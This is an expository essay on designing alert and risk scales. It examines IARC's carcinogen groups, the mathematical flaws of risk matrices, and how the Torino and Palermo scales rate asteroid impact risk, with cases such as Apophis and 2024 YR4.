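Readers misunderstand the criteria for IARC's groups in a different way. Group 1 contains agents that are "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A those that are "probably" carcinogenic and Group 2B those that are "possibly" so. Group 3 is for agents that the evidence does not allow IARC to classify. The ranking describes how sure the experts are that an agent can cause cancer, at some dose and in some circumstances. Some other systems report this kind of confidence on a separate scale.

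In October 2015 IARC placed processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco smoking and asbestos. The Guardian's headline had processed meats ranking "alongside smoking as cancer causes". This was correct about the strength of the evidence, which IARC judged sufficient for both, but badly misleading as a guide to what to give up first. WHO's accompanying question-and-answer page cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco, roughly thirty times as many.

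Those totals depend partly on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, so they don't measure one person's risk. IARC's experts estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 percent. If 50 people in 1,000 would otherwise get the disease, eating that much every day would add 9 cases. Smokers are about 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer.

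The order of the groups can also mislead. NDMA, a contaminant found in some foods and medicines, is a potent carcinogen in laboratory animals. When processed meat entered Group 1, NDMA was in Group 2A because there was less evidence from humans. A reader who took the groups as a ranking of danger would have thought processed meat was more dangerous than NDMA.

WHO explained on its page that agents in the same group are not all equally dangerous, because the groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the level of risk. Three days after the announcement, WHO said in a further statement that IARC had not asked people to stop eating processed meat. IARC identifies hazards and leaves others to assess the risk. It identifies hazards even when the risk seems low, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise it.

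Some toxicologists consider this explanation inadequate. Alan Boobis and colleagues argued in 2016 that classification by hazard alone is outdated because it groups agents of very different potency, such as processed meat and mustard gas. They thought it led to health scares and unnecessary costs, and wanted assessments to include dose and exposure. Their objection is strongest where a classification triggers regulatory action. California, for example, added the weedkiller glyphosate to its official list of carcinogens in 2017 because IARC had put it in Group 2A. But exposure differs between countries and changes over time, so a single world ranking by risk would soon be wrong in some places. Regulators also have to know that something causes cancer before they can estimate how much it causes. The groups identify carcinogens reasonably well, but "Group 1" is a poor name for agents known to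 cause cancer.

The title of IARC's reports was part of the problem. For decades they were titled monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to humans, although their preamble said that they evaluated hazards. In 2019 IARC changed the title to refer to the identification of carcinogenic hazards.

### Checking the name

A designer can write the measured quantity into each level's name. "Phase 6" becomes "sustained outbreaks in at least two world regions", "Group 1" becomes "sufficient evidence that it causes cancer", and the British "severe" becomes "attack highly likely". If nobody can agree on the longer name, the level probably measures more than one thing.

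The designer should next ask what a reader would wrongly infer from the new name and do as a result. Someone who learns that outbreaks have reached a second region may still conclude that the disease has become deadlier and buy vaccine. The announcement should therefore give severity beside the spread, even if severity is listed as "not yet known". Someone who reads that there is sufficient evidence that ham causes cancer may still think it is as dangerous as cigarettes. Stating the added risk from eating a given amount each day would correct this. The designer should put the same question to anyone who plans to write the level into a contract or a law, because reaching that level will trigger the terms even if the drafters misunderstood the scale.

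## Scoring likelihood and severity in a risk matrix

An alert level that measures risk has to combine likelihood with severity. The usual tool is a risk matrix, which gives a score or colour for each pair of likelihood and severity bands. The Business Services Organisation of Northern Ireland's health service (BSO, 2026) publishes a typical example. Staff rate an event's consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and its likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), then multiply the two, so a major event (4) that is possible (3) scores 12. Scores from 1 to 3 count as low.

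The multiplication resembles the calculation of expected loss. But the band numbers are ordinal, so their product can put events in the wrong order.

### How multiplying reverses the order

Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, in five equal bands, so that band 3 covers 0.4 to 0.6.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 0.41 (band 3) | 0.41 (band 3) | 9 | 0.168 |
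| Event B | 0.99 (band 5) | 0.19 (band 1) | 5 | 0.188 |

Event A scores almost twice as high as event B, although B has the higher expected loss. With these bands, a cell's score is 25 times the highest expected loss possible in that cell. Expected losses range from 0.16 to 0.36 in A's cell and from 0 to 0.20 in B's. These ranges overlap, and the scores rank the two events in the wrong order because A is near the bottom of its range and B is near the top.

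Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C. A system that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, while one that spills 10 pounds once a week loses only 10. Both would arguably count as frequent. But the standard rates the severity of each spill, so the small spills come out as medium risk and the large one as high. This ranking is wrong if harm depends on the total amount of fuel, though it might be right if the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not 10 pounds.

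### Cox's conditions and what follows from them

Better scores can't remove every reversal, because the grid limits what a matrix can do. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out those limits for matrices with green cells for the lowest risks, red for the highest and yellow for those between. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's three conditions, taking risk to be likelihood times severity.

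Weak consistency requires every event in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every event in a green cell. Betweenness requires any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one to cross a yellow cell, so a small rise in likelihood and severity never moves an event straight from green to red.

Consistent colouring requires events with equal expected loss to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected loss curve downwards across the grid while the cells have horizontal and vertical edges. Cox therefore required it only for red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains expected losses as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains expected losses as low as those in other green cells and none as high as those in any red cell. A cell can be yellow only if it lies between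 a red cell and a green one, or if it contains some expected losses higher than some in red cells and others lower than some in green cells.

Weak consistency alone implies that a green cell and a red cell can't share an edge. Suppose severity runs along the bottom of the grid and likelihood up the side, and a green cell shares a vertical edge with a red cell on its right. A green event beside the top of that edge and a red event beside the bottom have almost the same severity. The green event is more likely, so it has the higher expected loss, which contradicts weak consistency. The same argument works for a horizontal edge.

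Red cells can't be in the bottom row or the left column either. Those cells reach down to zero likelihood or zero severity, so they contain events with almost no expected loss, and many events in the green corner cell are worse. The matrix also needs at least three colours, because with only two, any path through neighbouring cells from the green corner at the bottom left to the red corner at the top right would pass directly from green to red.

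Adding betweenness and consistent colouring gives Cox's theorem, which states that every cell in the bottom row and left column is green, and no cell in the next row up or the next column to the right is red. Eight to Late sketches the reasoning. Lines of low expected loss run from the green corner cell along the bottom row and up the left column without touching a red cell, so consistent colouring and betweenness require those cells to be green. The next row and column can't contain red because they share edges with these green cells.

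With three colours, there is only one way to colour a 3×3 grid and one way to colour a 4×4 grid. A 5×5 grid with equal bands has two, and Krisper shows this one:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
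| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Seventeen of the 25 cells are green. Events A and B both fall in green cells, so this matrix avoids reversing their order only because it doesn't rank them. It can still rank other pairs in the wrong order. An event with a likelihood of 0.99 and a severity of 0.39 is green, with an expected loss of 0.386. An event with a likelihood of 0.61 and a severity of 0.61 is yellow, although its expected loss is only 0.372. Cox's conditions ensure that red events have a higher expected loss than green ones, but they don't ensure that yellow events are ranked correctly against either.

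### Range compression and negative correlation

A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox called range compression. In the grid above, the bottom left cell contains events with an expected loss of nearly 0.04 and others with a millionth of that. The colours guarantee the order of two events only if one is red and the other green. If events were spread evenly over the grid, about 16 percent of pairs would meet this condition (2 × 17/25 × 3/25). Cox found that typical matrices may compare fewer than 10 percent of random pairs correctly and unambiguously.

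A matrix can also do worse than chance if severe events tend to be unlikely. Cox showed this with a 2×2 grid and events whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. The boundary between low and high is 0.5 on each axis. The matrix rates an event as low risk if both its likelihood and severity are low, and as medium risk if only one is.

Likelihood and severity are both low when severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the expected loss is then between 0.125 and 0.141. For any other severity, one of the two is high and the expected loss is below 0.125. Every risk rated medium is therefore smaller than every risk rated low. Using the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low risk is worse would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time. This happens because two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal, but this matrix gives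 its higher rating to unequal pairs.

The likelihood and severity of real hazards are often somewhat negatively correlated, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took the frequency of each infection from Canadian data, mostly on blood donors, and assigned each a severity between 10 and 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81.

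The matrix nevertheless put the infections in roughly the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated a medium risk, had a calculated risk of 90, and all the low risks had smaller values. Range compression was severe, with low risks ranging from 0.003 to 3. But the researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented hazards based on a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with values of 0.21 and 0.50, well below the value for TT virus, which was rated low.

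Negative correlation therefore makes reversals possible but not inevitable. The test was small, and its severity values were judgments in powers of ten. It also used a grid with logarithmic bands, which are less prone to large reversals than the equal bands in Cox's example.

### Adding the band numbers instead

On a logarithmic scale, each band spans an equal ratio instead of an equal distance, as in 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends such scales because they distinguish better between hazards that differ by large factors. They also give a mathematical basis for combining band numbers.

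Let p be an event's likelihood and x its severity. If every band spans a factor of r, an event in likelihood band i has a likelihood of roughly rⁱ times a constant, and an event in severity band j has a severity of roughly rʲ times another constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(p × x) = log p + log x ≈ (i + j) × log r + constant

The sum of the band numbers therefore approximates the logarithm of the expected loss. Suppose each band covers a doubling, with band 5 from 0.5 to 1, band 4 from 0.25 to 0.5 and band 3 from 0.125 to 0.25. Event A is in band 4 for both likelihood and severity, and event B is in bands 5 and 3, so both score 8. Their expected losses are 0.168 and 0.188, so a tie is reasonable.

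Some error remains because an event can be anywhere in its band. Two events with the same sum can differ in expected loss by a factor of up to r², which is 4 for doubling bands and 100 for tenfold bands. If their sums differ by one, the order can be wrong, but only when the expected losses are within a factor of r of each other. For example, an event with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.26 gets 9 points, but its expected loss of 0.133 is less than that of event A, which gets 8 points. If the sums differ by two or more, the order is always right. These limits hold for any correlation between likelihood and severity.

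Narrower bands reduce the error but make the grid larger. Covering a millionfold range takes 6 tenfold bands or 20 doubling bands. The limits do not hold for bands with no lower or upper end, such as "less than 1 percent" or "more than $20 million", because two events in the same band can differ by any factor.

Multiplying the numbers of logarithmic bands brings back the original problem and would understate rare catastrophes compared with moderate events. An event in severity band 5 and likelihood band 1 would score 5, while an event in band 3 for both would score 9, even though both pairs add up to 6 and cover the same range of expected losses.

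Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers rate how severe a possible accident is, how often drivers are exposed to the situation and how easily they can control it, then add the three ratings. A total of up to 6 requires only ordinary quality management, and totals of 7 to 10 correspond to increasingly demanding safety levels, from A to D. Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ordinal ranks is weaker here because the scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step multiplies the underlying quantity by about the same factor.

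Krisper's complaint about vague boundaries is harder to answer. The standard describes one exposure band as "a few times a year" and the next as "once a month or more often", so it is unclear which band covers a situation that arises eight times a year. A one-point difference can lower a component from level D to level C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

### Events with several possible outcomes

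Multiplication and addition both need one likelihood and one severity for each event. But many hazards have a range of outcomes, and the rating can depend on how the assessor divides up those outcomes. Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, illustrate this with rainfall warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025). Their example treats any probability below 10 percent as "unlikely".

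Suppose a forecaster sees a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Each is unlikely, so the matrix gives no warning. Another forecaster sees an 11 percent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and the matrix gives a yellow warning. The first forecast is more threatening, since it has a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain.

Taggart and Wilke avoid this by nesting the severity categories. The forecaster estimates the probability of moderate rain or worse, then of severe rain or worse, then of extreme rain, as in Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Each estimate selects a cell in the matrix, and the public warning is the highest level among those cells. Moving to a higher likelihood or severity in the matrix never lowers the level.

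This method needs no score, because designers give each cell of the matrix its warning level in advance. The categories have numerical boundaries, so the agency can also compare forecasts with what happened. In the example, the thresholds for moderate, severe and extreme are 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in 24 hours.

Such precision also exposes mistakes in the layout. The UK Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its lowest likelihood band. Taggart and Wilke point out that, read literally, these cells would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning, since severe weather is always at least "unlikely". In practice, the Met Office requires some small positive likelihood before it issues a yellow warning.

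### The oil and gas review

The most detailed criticism of matrices in use comes from the oil industry. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed 120 published before 2000 and kept the 68 others that both recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30.

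All 30 matrices in the review broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, every outcome in the red cells could have a lower expected loss than an outcome in a yellow cell. In the review's example, a 5 percent chance of losing $250 million is yellow, although its expected loss of $12.5 million is higher than the $11.25 million for a 45 percent chance of losing $25 million, which is red. The top severity band began at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would fall in the same band as a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

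Most of the papers in the review gave the worst band the highest number, but five gave it the lowest. The review also reworked a published example about drilling a well, and the table shows the scores under both conventions, with the order of priority in brackets. The expected losses use the review's representative figures of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million for the three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
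|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) | $1.20 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) | $2.50 million |

With the bands numbered in the usual direction, the ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking by expected loss. Reversing the numbering moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. Adding the band numbers would avoid this problem, because reversing the numbering also reverses the order of the sums.

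Small changes to the bands had similar effects. The review tried probability bands that began at 1 percent and grew by a constant factor. Raising the factor from 2.20 to 2.25 dropped the blowout from joint first to last, because a band boundary moved from just below its 5 percent probability to just above it.

In the six papers with enough data, 83 percent of probability ratings and 52 percent of consequence ratings were in the middle of the scale. Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that people avoid extreme ratings, which compresses the range further. The evidence is weak because 60 percent of evenly spread ratings on a five-band scale would fall in the middle three bands, and many of the outcomes may really have been middling.

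The review sampled only papers that promoted matrices, so it does not show how common these faults are across the industry. It also did not measure whether companies that used matrices made worse decisions. The reviewers knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they concede that using one may be better than doing nothing.

### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much in practice. Talbot (2018), a risk management writer, values matrices because they start discussions, keep workshops on track, direct attention to the main risks and present complex data concisely. He objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people use the drug. This is a fair point about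 careless scoring, but Cox's theorem applies to any matrix with bands that start at zero, however careful its users are.

Screening is a more promising use. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift", so that engineers can analyse the most significant safety issues in more detail. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions can at least separate red risks from green ones. But engineers may never look again at a hazard they wrongly reject. A team that scores hazards by adding logarithmic band numbers can guard against this by rejecting only those at least two points below its cut-off. None of the rejected hazards can then have a higher expected loss than a hazard at the cut-off, provided the bands have upper and lower limits.

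Even then, the team might reject a thousand small hazards that together matter more than one large one. The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists among the limitations of matrices that users can't add up low risks to see whether they amount to a medium one.

The benefits for discussion are harder to establish. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when Bratvold criticised matrices at a 2013 conference, practitioners replied that they were good communication tools, and he answered that they led to "the wrong conversation". The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports from more than 11,000 hazard reviews that matrices detract from brainstorming and do not improve the judgment of expert teams, but this is weak evidence because the company is describing its own work. In any case, a team can discuss how likely and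 how severe an accident would be without multiplying the two scores.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, states that a shared grid should make ratings more consistent and easier for others to check. But it also cites work by Ball and Watt in which risk ratings varied vastly from person to person. Numerical boundaries would remove some of this disagreement, but not disagreement about the hazards themselves.

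Vatanpour and colleagues would still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. This is sensible because even a correct ranking leaves out what can be done about each risk and how much that would cost. For example, a red risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a yellow one that is cheap to fix.

In an alert scale, many of the problems come from sorting likelihood and severity into bands before combining them. Designers who have numbers for both can multiply them and sort only the product into levels. Those who have only rough estimates can use equal-ratio bands, add the band numbers, and treat scores one point apart as too close to rank.

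## Combining measured probability and energy: the asteroid scales

Astronomers who track asteroids have numbers for both likelihood and severity. They calculate an asteroid's orbit from its positions in the sky, then use the orbit to calculate the probability that it will hit the Earth on a given date. They estimate its size roughly from its brightness, and use its size and speed to calculate the energy of an impact in megatons of TNT. Two scales combine these numbers. The Torino Scale gives the public a level from 0 to 10, and the Palermo Scale gives specialists a continuous score. Neither scale ranks asteroids by expected energy, which is the probability multiplied by the energy.

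Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began thinking about such a scale in the early 1990s. He hoped it would prevent scares like the one over asteroid 1997 XF11, which prompted the New York Post headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye" in March 1998. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*, he wanted people to treat the levels as Californians treat earthquake magnitudes, shrugging off a 1 but not a 6. Astronomers adopted the scale at a workshop in Turin (Torino) in June 1999. Binzel set it out in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), where he accepted that no one-dimensional scale could capture the problem perfectly and recommended always reporting the encounter date with the level.

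### Eleven regions on a chart

The Torino chart plots impact probability, p, against energy in megatons, E, on logarithmic axes. Lines at 1 and 99 percent probability split the chart into three strips. Below 1 percent, sloping lines of constant x = E × p^1.5 separate the levels. One of these lines continues into the middle strip, where it separates level 4 from level 5.

| Level | Probability of impact | Other conditions |
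|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | E below 1, or x below 0.0001 |
| 1 | Below 1% | E at least 1, x from 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| 2 | Below 1% | E at least 1, x from 0.1 to 100 |
| 3 | 1% to 99% | E from 1 to 100 |
| 4 | 1% to 99% | E at least 100, x below 100 |
| 5 | 1% to 99% | E below 100,000, x at least 100 |
| 6 | Below 1% | x at least 100 |
| 7 | 1% to 99% | E at least 100,000 |
| 8 | At least 99% | E from 1 to 100 |
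| 9 | At least 99% | E from 100 to 100,000 |
| 10 | At least 99% | E at least 100,000 |

Impacts of up to about 100 megatons would cause local destruction, those of up to about 100,000 megatons regional devastation, and larger ones a global catastrophe.

The level therefore depends on the region an asteroid falls in, not on a product. Even x differs from expected energy, because it gives more weight to probability. If the probability falls tenfold, the energy has to be 32 times greater to keep x the same, but only ten times greater to keep the expected energy the same. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, point out that the Torino Scale consequently underplays very large impacts and overplays small ones. (Their text prints the exponent as −3/2, but the boundaries on the chart require +3/2.)

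Energy is also an incomplete measure of harm. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) points out that neither asteroid scale considers where the object would land, although the same impact would do far more damage near a large city than in a desert. The cut-off at 1 megaton also excludes some harmful events. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about 0.5 megatons, so it would have been at level 0 even if astronomers had predicted it with certainty. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA.

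### Jumps and reversals

The regions can rank asteroids in a strange order. *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies*, a blog post from 2025, criticises the scale for putting a 5-kilometre asteroid with a 98 percent chance of hitting the Earth at level 7, but a 25-metre one with a 99 percent chance at level 8. The chart does give these levels, although the smaller asteroid only just reaches level 8. At 20 kilometres a second, it carries about 1 megaton, so a slightly slower one would be at level 0.

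The table below applies the chart to an asteroid about 2.5 kilometres across, with an energy of 1 million megatons, and to one about 30 metres across, with an energy of 2 megatons.

| Energy (megatons) | Probability | Torino level | Expected energy (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 7 | 980,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22% | 6 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 1% | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21% | 2 | 2,100 |

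A rise in impact probability from 0.21 to 0.22 percent moves the larger asteroid up four levels, from 2 to 6, because those levels share a boundary. Before the rise, it ranks below an asteroid with a 1 percent chance of a local impact, even though its expected energy is about 100,000 times as great. The blog post also correctly objects that several levels meet at single points. At a probability of 1 percent and an energy of 100,000 megatons, levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 all touch, so a tiny revision to either estimate could produce any of the five.

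Some of these reversals are defensible if the level is meant to guide action. A local impact that is certain may require an evacuation, whereas a 0.2 percent chance of a global catastrophe first requires more observations. But this doesn't justify ranking a 98 percent chance of global catastrophe below a 99 percent chance of local damage, since people would already try to deflect the larger asteroid at 98 percent.

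Level 3 has the opposite problem: it covers situations that call for different responses. An 8-megaton asteroid stays at level 3 whether its impact probability is 3 percent or 95 percent. The official description of the levels, also titled *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, predicts that new observations will "most likely" return a level 3 object to level 0, which is true at 3 percent but not at 95 percent.

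### The Palermo Scale

Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo Scale because specialists had to rank many unlikely impacts, most of them at Torino level 0. They wanted a continuous score that also took account of the impact date. The Torino Scale assigns a possible impact in 90 days the same level as an otherwise identical one in 90 years.

The Palermo Scale compares a predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit the Earth in the meantime. Chesley and colleagues estimate the background frequency, f, as

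f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year

If the possible impact is T years away, its Palermo value is

P = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ]

A value of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a background impact over the same period. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 means it is a hundred times as likely.

In February 2025, for example, the estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 peaked at about 3 percent, with almost eight years to go. Borzych gives an estimated diameter of 56 metres and an impact speed of 17 kilometres a second, which imply an energy of about 8 megatons. The background frequency for that energy is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or 0.0057 a year, which is one impact every 176 years. Over eight years this adds up to 0.045. Dividing 0.03 by 0.045 gives about 0.66, and the logarithm of that is about −0.2. At its peak probability, the asteroid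 was therefore about two-thirds as likely to hit the Earth as some other object of at least that energy over the same period.

The formula can also be written as a sum:

P = 1.52 + log₁₀ p + 0.8 log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T

This works like adding the band numbers of a logarithmic risk matrix, but without rounding. If the five asteroids in the table were all due in 20 years, their Palermo values would be 0.5, 5.0, 2.4, −1.5 and 2.3, from top to bottom. The three large asteroids now rank highest, and raising the impact probability from 0.21 to 0.22 percent adds only 0.02.

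The Palermo Scale doesn't rank by expected energy either. It takes an 18-fold rise in energy to offset a tenfold fall in probability, and impacts further in the future count for less. Chesley and colleagues give the example of Eros, a large asteroid that has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, against about 0.24 for 2024 YR4 at its peak, but its Palermo value is only −3.9. They conclude that the impact might worry people in the distant future, but not people today.

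An object with a high Palermo value can also be harmless. An object of 0.01 megatons that was certain to hit tomorrow would score about +2.5, because a background impact on any given day is so unlikely, but it would probably do no damage on the ground. Chesley and colleagues accept that anyone interpreting a very probable collision has to consider its energy separately, so they publish expected energy alongside the Palermo value.

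### Why the probability rises before it falls

The probability of an impact depends mostly on how well astronomers know the asteroid's orbit. After a few nights of observations, the asteroid could still be anywhere in a long, narrow strip of space when it nears the Earth. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers.

Suppose the strip is 1 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3 percent of the strip. New observations then rule out a tenth of the strip. Nine times out of ten, the Earth is in the part that remains, and the probability of impact rises to 1.4 percent. One time in ten, the Earth is in the part ruled out, and the probability drops to zero. On average, it stays at 1.3 percent.

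As observations continue, the probability tends to climb in small steps until it either falls toward zero or, much less often, approaches 100 percent. The fall can take several days because the real strip has no sharp edges. So a rise is normal even for an asteroid that will miss, but it is still meaningful, because an asteroid at 3 percent is more dangerous than one at 1 percent.

The blog post criticises commentators who said they weren't worried about 2024 YR4 because they expected its impact probability to fall to zero. A 3 percent risk already implies a 97 percent chance of that outcome, so expecting it is no reason to discount the risk further. Two asteroids have reached about 3 percent, and both turned out to be safe. If the calculations were correct, the chance of two misses was about 94 percent, so this record is little evidence that astronomers exaggerate.

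*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) suggests a different figure, which relates the background rate of impacts to how often monitoring systems announce a threat. This figure could help people put a typical announcement in context. It is less useful for an asteroid with a 3 percent chance of impact calculated from its own orbit, because most announcements concern far smaller probabilities.

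### Apophis and the new wording

The first of those two asteroids was Apophis, which in December 2004 reached Torino level 4, the highest level any asteroid has had. Its probability of hitting the Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7 percent. The alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found images of Apophis from three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). An asteroid of its size, about 350 metres across, would release roughly 1,000 megatons. This gives a Palermo value of about +1, so the predicted impact was about ten times as likely as a background impact.

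By then Binzel and his colleagues had decided to change the scale's wording. Level 1 had originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers took this to mean that they should keep observing the object, but Binzel found that the public heard something more sinister, a reaction he describes in Rayl's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (2005) as "uh-oh, astronomers are worried". The new wording describes such a discovery as "routine". MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reported that Levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", while the calculations stayed the same.

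Binzel had also followed the criticism of the American terrorism colours, which gave no guidance on when to be concerned. The revised Torino wording gives that guidance, based on the date of the encounter as well as the level. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. By that standard, 2024 YR4 deserved public attention at level 3, but Apophis did not at level 4 because its encounter was more than 24 years away.

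Benny Peiser of Liverpool John Moores University argued in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* that both scales ignored the reliability of the observations. A rival measure, the Purgatorio Ratio, compared the length of the observed path with the time left before the possible impact. The probability already reflects uncertainty about the orbit, so lowering the level for sparse data would count some of that uncertainty twice. But Peiser was right that a probability based on a few nights of observations is more likely to change soon, and neither scale shows this.

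### 2024 YR4 at level 3

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group, independently calculated a probability of about 0.05 percent that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. Their estimates were within 20 percent of one another, but NASA's centre put the asteroid at level 0 and the other two at level 1. The boundary between these levels is at 0.054 percent for an asteroid with an impact energy of 8 megatons.

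The probability passed 1 percent on January 27, 2025, and the asteroid went straight from level 1 to level 3, because no asteroid of its energy can be at level 2. On February 18, NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent, while the other two centres had 2.8 and 2.3 percent. The centres disagreed more than in December, but all three estimates were well inside level 3. Uncertainty about the asteroid's size didn't affect the level either, since level 3 covers the whole range estimated at the time, 40 to 90 metres, or about 3 to 34 megatons.

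Two days after the peak, the probability fell below 1 percent. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, report that the possibility of the asteroid hitting Earth in 2032 was formally excluded on March 8. There was still a small chance that it would hit the Moon, but neither scale covers lunar impacts. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) excluded that possibility using observations from the James Webb Space Telescope.

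Borzych writes that NASA made few early statements because it didn't want to overdramatise a threat that would probably disappear. ESA advised its partners to explain that a 1 percent chance of impact also means a 99 percent chance of a miss. Griffin recalls in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that some of the press still called the asteroid a "city killer". An asteroid researcher writing for Georgia Tech concluded from the questions people asked him that they had not always understood the accurate information they were given.

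These are anecdotes, and nobody can yet say whether the 2005 wording made people calmer or better informed. Better evidence may take some time. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, note that little research has examined how the public and emergency managers perceive impact risk. They plan to start interviewing emergency managers and asteroid experts in spring 2027, and will also survey the public.

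### Public notice and specialist ranking

The Torino Scale works best as a public notice. A journalist can look up level 1 and learn that the discovery is routine, without interpreting a negative logarithm. Each level covers a broad region, so it stays the same as estimates of size and probability change, except near a boundary. But the notice is incomplete without the probability and date of impact, and the level is a poor guide to which of two asteroids is more dangerous.

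The 2024 YR4 case also showed that a level meant to reassure the public can fail to alert specialists. The asteroid reached level 1 on December 29 or 30, but the only available radar could observe it no later than the 29th. Radar might have settled within days whether it would hit Earth. Astronomers who study asteroids' physical properties did not usually follow the risk lists, and they missed other early opportunities because they had not heard about the asteroid. The public could safely ignore level 1, but these astronomers needed an immediate alert. NASA has since experimented with an automatic one.

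Specialists use the Palermo Scale to set priorities. The three centres checked one another's first results for 2024 YR4 before publishing them because the Palermo value was above −2. ESA (2026) ranks the most notable additions to its risk list by Palermo value and reports that no object added in 2025 still had a value above −3. The score suits this work because small changes in the estimates produce small changes in the ranking, and specialists can look up the energy of any object near the top.

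For larger decisions, institutions rely on neither scale. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has an impact probability above 1 percent. An advisory group of space agencies considers planning a mission if the object is also larger than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away. These rules keep probability, size and date separate, and they allow for judgment. When 2024 YR4 met all three conditions, the group decided to wait until the asteroid had faded from view, since better data might make a mission unnecessary.

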